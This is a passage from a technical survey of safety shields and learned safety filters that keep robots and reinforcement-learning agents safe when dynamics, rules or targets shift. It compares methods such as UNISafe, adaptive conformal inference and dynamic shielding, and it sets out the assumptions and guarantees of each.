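The functions g are neural networks that the researchers train in advance and then leave fixed. As the robot moves, a least-squares fit to its recent experience finds the weights b, which describe the current dynamics. The policy also receives these weights, so it can adapt without retraining.

When the robot is near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads. It subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors and picks at random among the safest actions that still pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the best score. The theorem states that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

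δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε is the average probability that no action passes. With the δ of 2% used in the experiments, the bound is 2% if some action always passes and 11.8% if none passes in 10% of steps. The theorem does not limit ε. Even a bound of 2% is weak, because the base algorithm without a shield violated the rules in fewer than 2% of training steps in five of the eight combinations of robot and task.

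During training, the parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with extra obstacles in three of the four tasks. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training term that discourages unsafe actions. In the tests, this combination balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those were given the true parameters. During training, with ten sampled actions, the combination lowered the violation rate in four of the eight cases and raised it in the other four, each time by less than half a percentage point.

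The shield protects least just after the parameters change, because for the first 100 steps of each episode it is still collecting prediction errors and works without the safety margin.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A robot that works from camera images often relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how this state will change. A safety filter can learn the value V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability inside the world model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car that had to avoid a region that no training run had entered. When they simulated the car driving into this region, the world model predicted that it would jump out to a safe place. A filter that learns from such predictions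 can rate the region as safe.

UNISafe adds an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same prediction task from different starting weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where they had less data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the predicted state as a failure, just like a collision. UNISafe also learns a fallback policy that steers the robot away from both kinds of failure instead of simply stopping it.

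In one simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that guarded only against known failures.

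Conformal prediction sets the threshold, using runs that resemble the training data. This guarantees that familiar states rarely cause a false alarm, but not that dangerous unfamiliar states exceed the threshold. In a car simulation, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

### When all the predictions are wrong in the same way

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a shift that this kind of filter misses. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The UNISafe filter did not react, and the car hit an obstacle.

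The ensemble's disagreement stayed low because the car's positions, headings and steering commands were all similar to those in training. Every network had been trained on cars at normal speed, so they all predicted normal speed. Disagreement can reveal gaps in the training data, but here the data were out of date rather than incomplete.

A second filter failed for a related reason. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold at which the safe policy takes over, based on errors in the filter's own safety estimates. They report fewer violations than with a fixed threshold, especially under unfamiliar conditions, and call their guarantee "soft". In the slippery region, however, the filter compared two estimates from the same wrong world model. The estimates were consistent, so the error score stayed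 at zero for several steps after the car entered.

Cao and Bansal instead measure prediction error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the next camera image. The filter then uses the lowest value of V that it can find within a certain radius of its next prediction. Larger errors widen the radius, so the filter intervenes earlier. When the car entered the slippery region, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

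### How wide should the margin be?

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Where ordinary conformal prediction fixes the radius in advance, this version corrects it as it goes. It keeps a number α_t, which starts at the target miss rate α, and sets the radius to cover a share 1 − α_t of past errors. After each step,

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss)

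where "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. With α = 5% and λ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which widens the radius. A step without a miss raises it by only 0.0005, so 19 of them offset one miss. If α_t falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite.

After T steps, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

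The bound holds for any sequence of errors, however abruptly conditions change. After 1,000 steps with the values above, it is 0.96 / 10, or 9.6 percentage points. Taken literally, it allows up to 146 misses instead of 50.

The actual excess is much smaller, because the formula covers deviations in both directions. The changes to α_t add up to λT times the target minus the miss rate. α_t cannot fall below −λ, since an infinite radius rules out further misses. Starting from 0.05, it can fall by at most 0.06, so the miss rate can exceed the target by at most 0.6 points.

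An infinite radius would make the robot follow its fallback policy whenever any state at all is unsafe, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value based on test runs. The cap weakens the guarantee considerably. With the settings of their hardware experiment, the theorem states that in at least 75% of runs the miss rate is at most

20% + 25% + 17% = 62%

if a run lasts 100 steps, or about seven seconds. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the test runs, which is exactly what a shift can change.

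As with the taxiing aircraft, a miss does not necessarily cause an accident, and because V is learned, an error in it can cause one even when no prediction misses. The guarantee also does not determine when misses occur. A run with 950 good predictions followed by 50 misses meets the 5% target, and those misses could fall in the last 50 steps before the wall.

### A vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which failed. In some tests, its images arrived up to four steps late, or its time step did not match the robot's. Under these shifts, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than Huriot and colleagues' filter. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.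 Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished under the shifts, because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

They then had a real arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions, with four different filters, which makes 480 runs:

- Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failures.
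- When the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, their filter and UNISafe still rescued many. The other two rescued very few.
- When images arrived ten steps late, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many as theirs.

Cao and Bansal suggest that UNISafe reacted too weakly to the delay because the old images still looked familiar. The recorded actions did not change when a filter intervened, so this experiment could not show whether the arm would stall. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others, but the arm needed a decision only every 67 milliseconds. They state that their method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee.

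### Rules that change during use

Sometimes the dynamics stay the same but the rule changes, as when a builder puts up a crane on the drone's route. Computing a new shield takes time, and computing one in advance for every possible map is infeasible, because 400 cells that may or may not contain an obstacle give 2⁴⁰⁰ maps.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one shield per cell in advance, each for an obstacle in that cell alone. When the robot detects several obstacles, the software keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave a state with no permitted action, for example if one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The software treats such a state as dangerous and works backwards from it, as in the usual safety game.

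The robot senses only its surroundings, so the shield treats everything beyond the sensor's range as an obstacle. If a newly detected obstacle leaves the new shield with no safe action for the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old shield until a new one has a safe action for its state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided that obstacles do not move and disturbances stay within a known bound.

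The tests covered 70 simulated navigation tasks. Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating a shield during use took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, which was up to five times faster than computing a new one. But the simulated robot acts every 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would come too late on a real robot that acts as often. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck.

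A target can also move. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers a drone that must return to a charger on a moving vehicle before a deadline. The drone knows the vehicle's top speed but not its route. Suppose the charger is 100 metres away, the vehicle can drive at 2 m/s, and 40 seconds remain. In the worst case, the drone has to cover 100 + 2 × 40 = 180 metres. If it flies at 10 m/s and the wind can slow it by 3 m/s, this takes about 26 seconds, so the drone can explore for another 14 seconds if it ends up no further from the charger. If the wind could slow it by 6 m/s, the trip might take 45 seconds, and the method could no longer guarantee that the drone would arrive in time.

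After a shift, a shield may keep the agent safe but leave it with a poor plan. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this for Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns from simulated experience. Its shield checks whether the current policy would become unsafe within the next N steps. If so, the shield copies the agent's value estimates for nearby states, updates the copy by simulating the shielded agent, and chooses the action from the copy rather than taking a fixed fallback or a random safe action.

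In grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best path. Jin and colleagues describe the method as robust to distribution shift without further training, but that result concerns performance. For safety, the shield relies on a controller that the designer supplies and, like other hard shields, on a model that includes every possible transition.

### What each method assumes about the shift

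All these methods work only if the shift is limited in size or speed, and data collected before the shift cannot confirm that limit.

| Method | Size of the shift | Speed of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with unknown quantities | The designer knows the worst possible values | The quantities stay fixed, or change by a known maximum per metre |
| Inferring hidden parameters | The learned functions can represent the new dynamics | The parameters stay fixed within an episode |
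| Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe | The networks disagree wherever their predictions are dangerously wrong | The fallback policy still has time to avoid the unfamiliar states |
| Widening the margin after errors | The errors stay within the cap on the radius | The first errors appear early enough for the fallback policy to work |
| Combining shields for new obstacles | The prepared shields cover every obstacle, and disturbances stay within a known bound | The obstacles do not move |
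| Meeting deadlines with moving targets | The wind stays within a known bound | The targets have a known top speed |
| Predictive shield for Dyna-Q | The safety model includes everything that can happen | For the best performance, the environment stays the same after the change |
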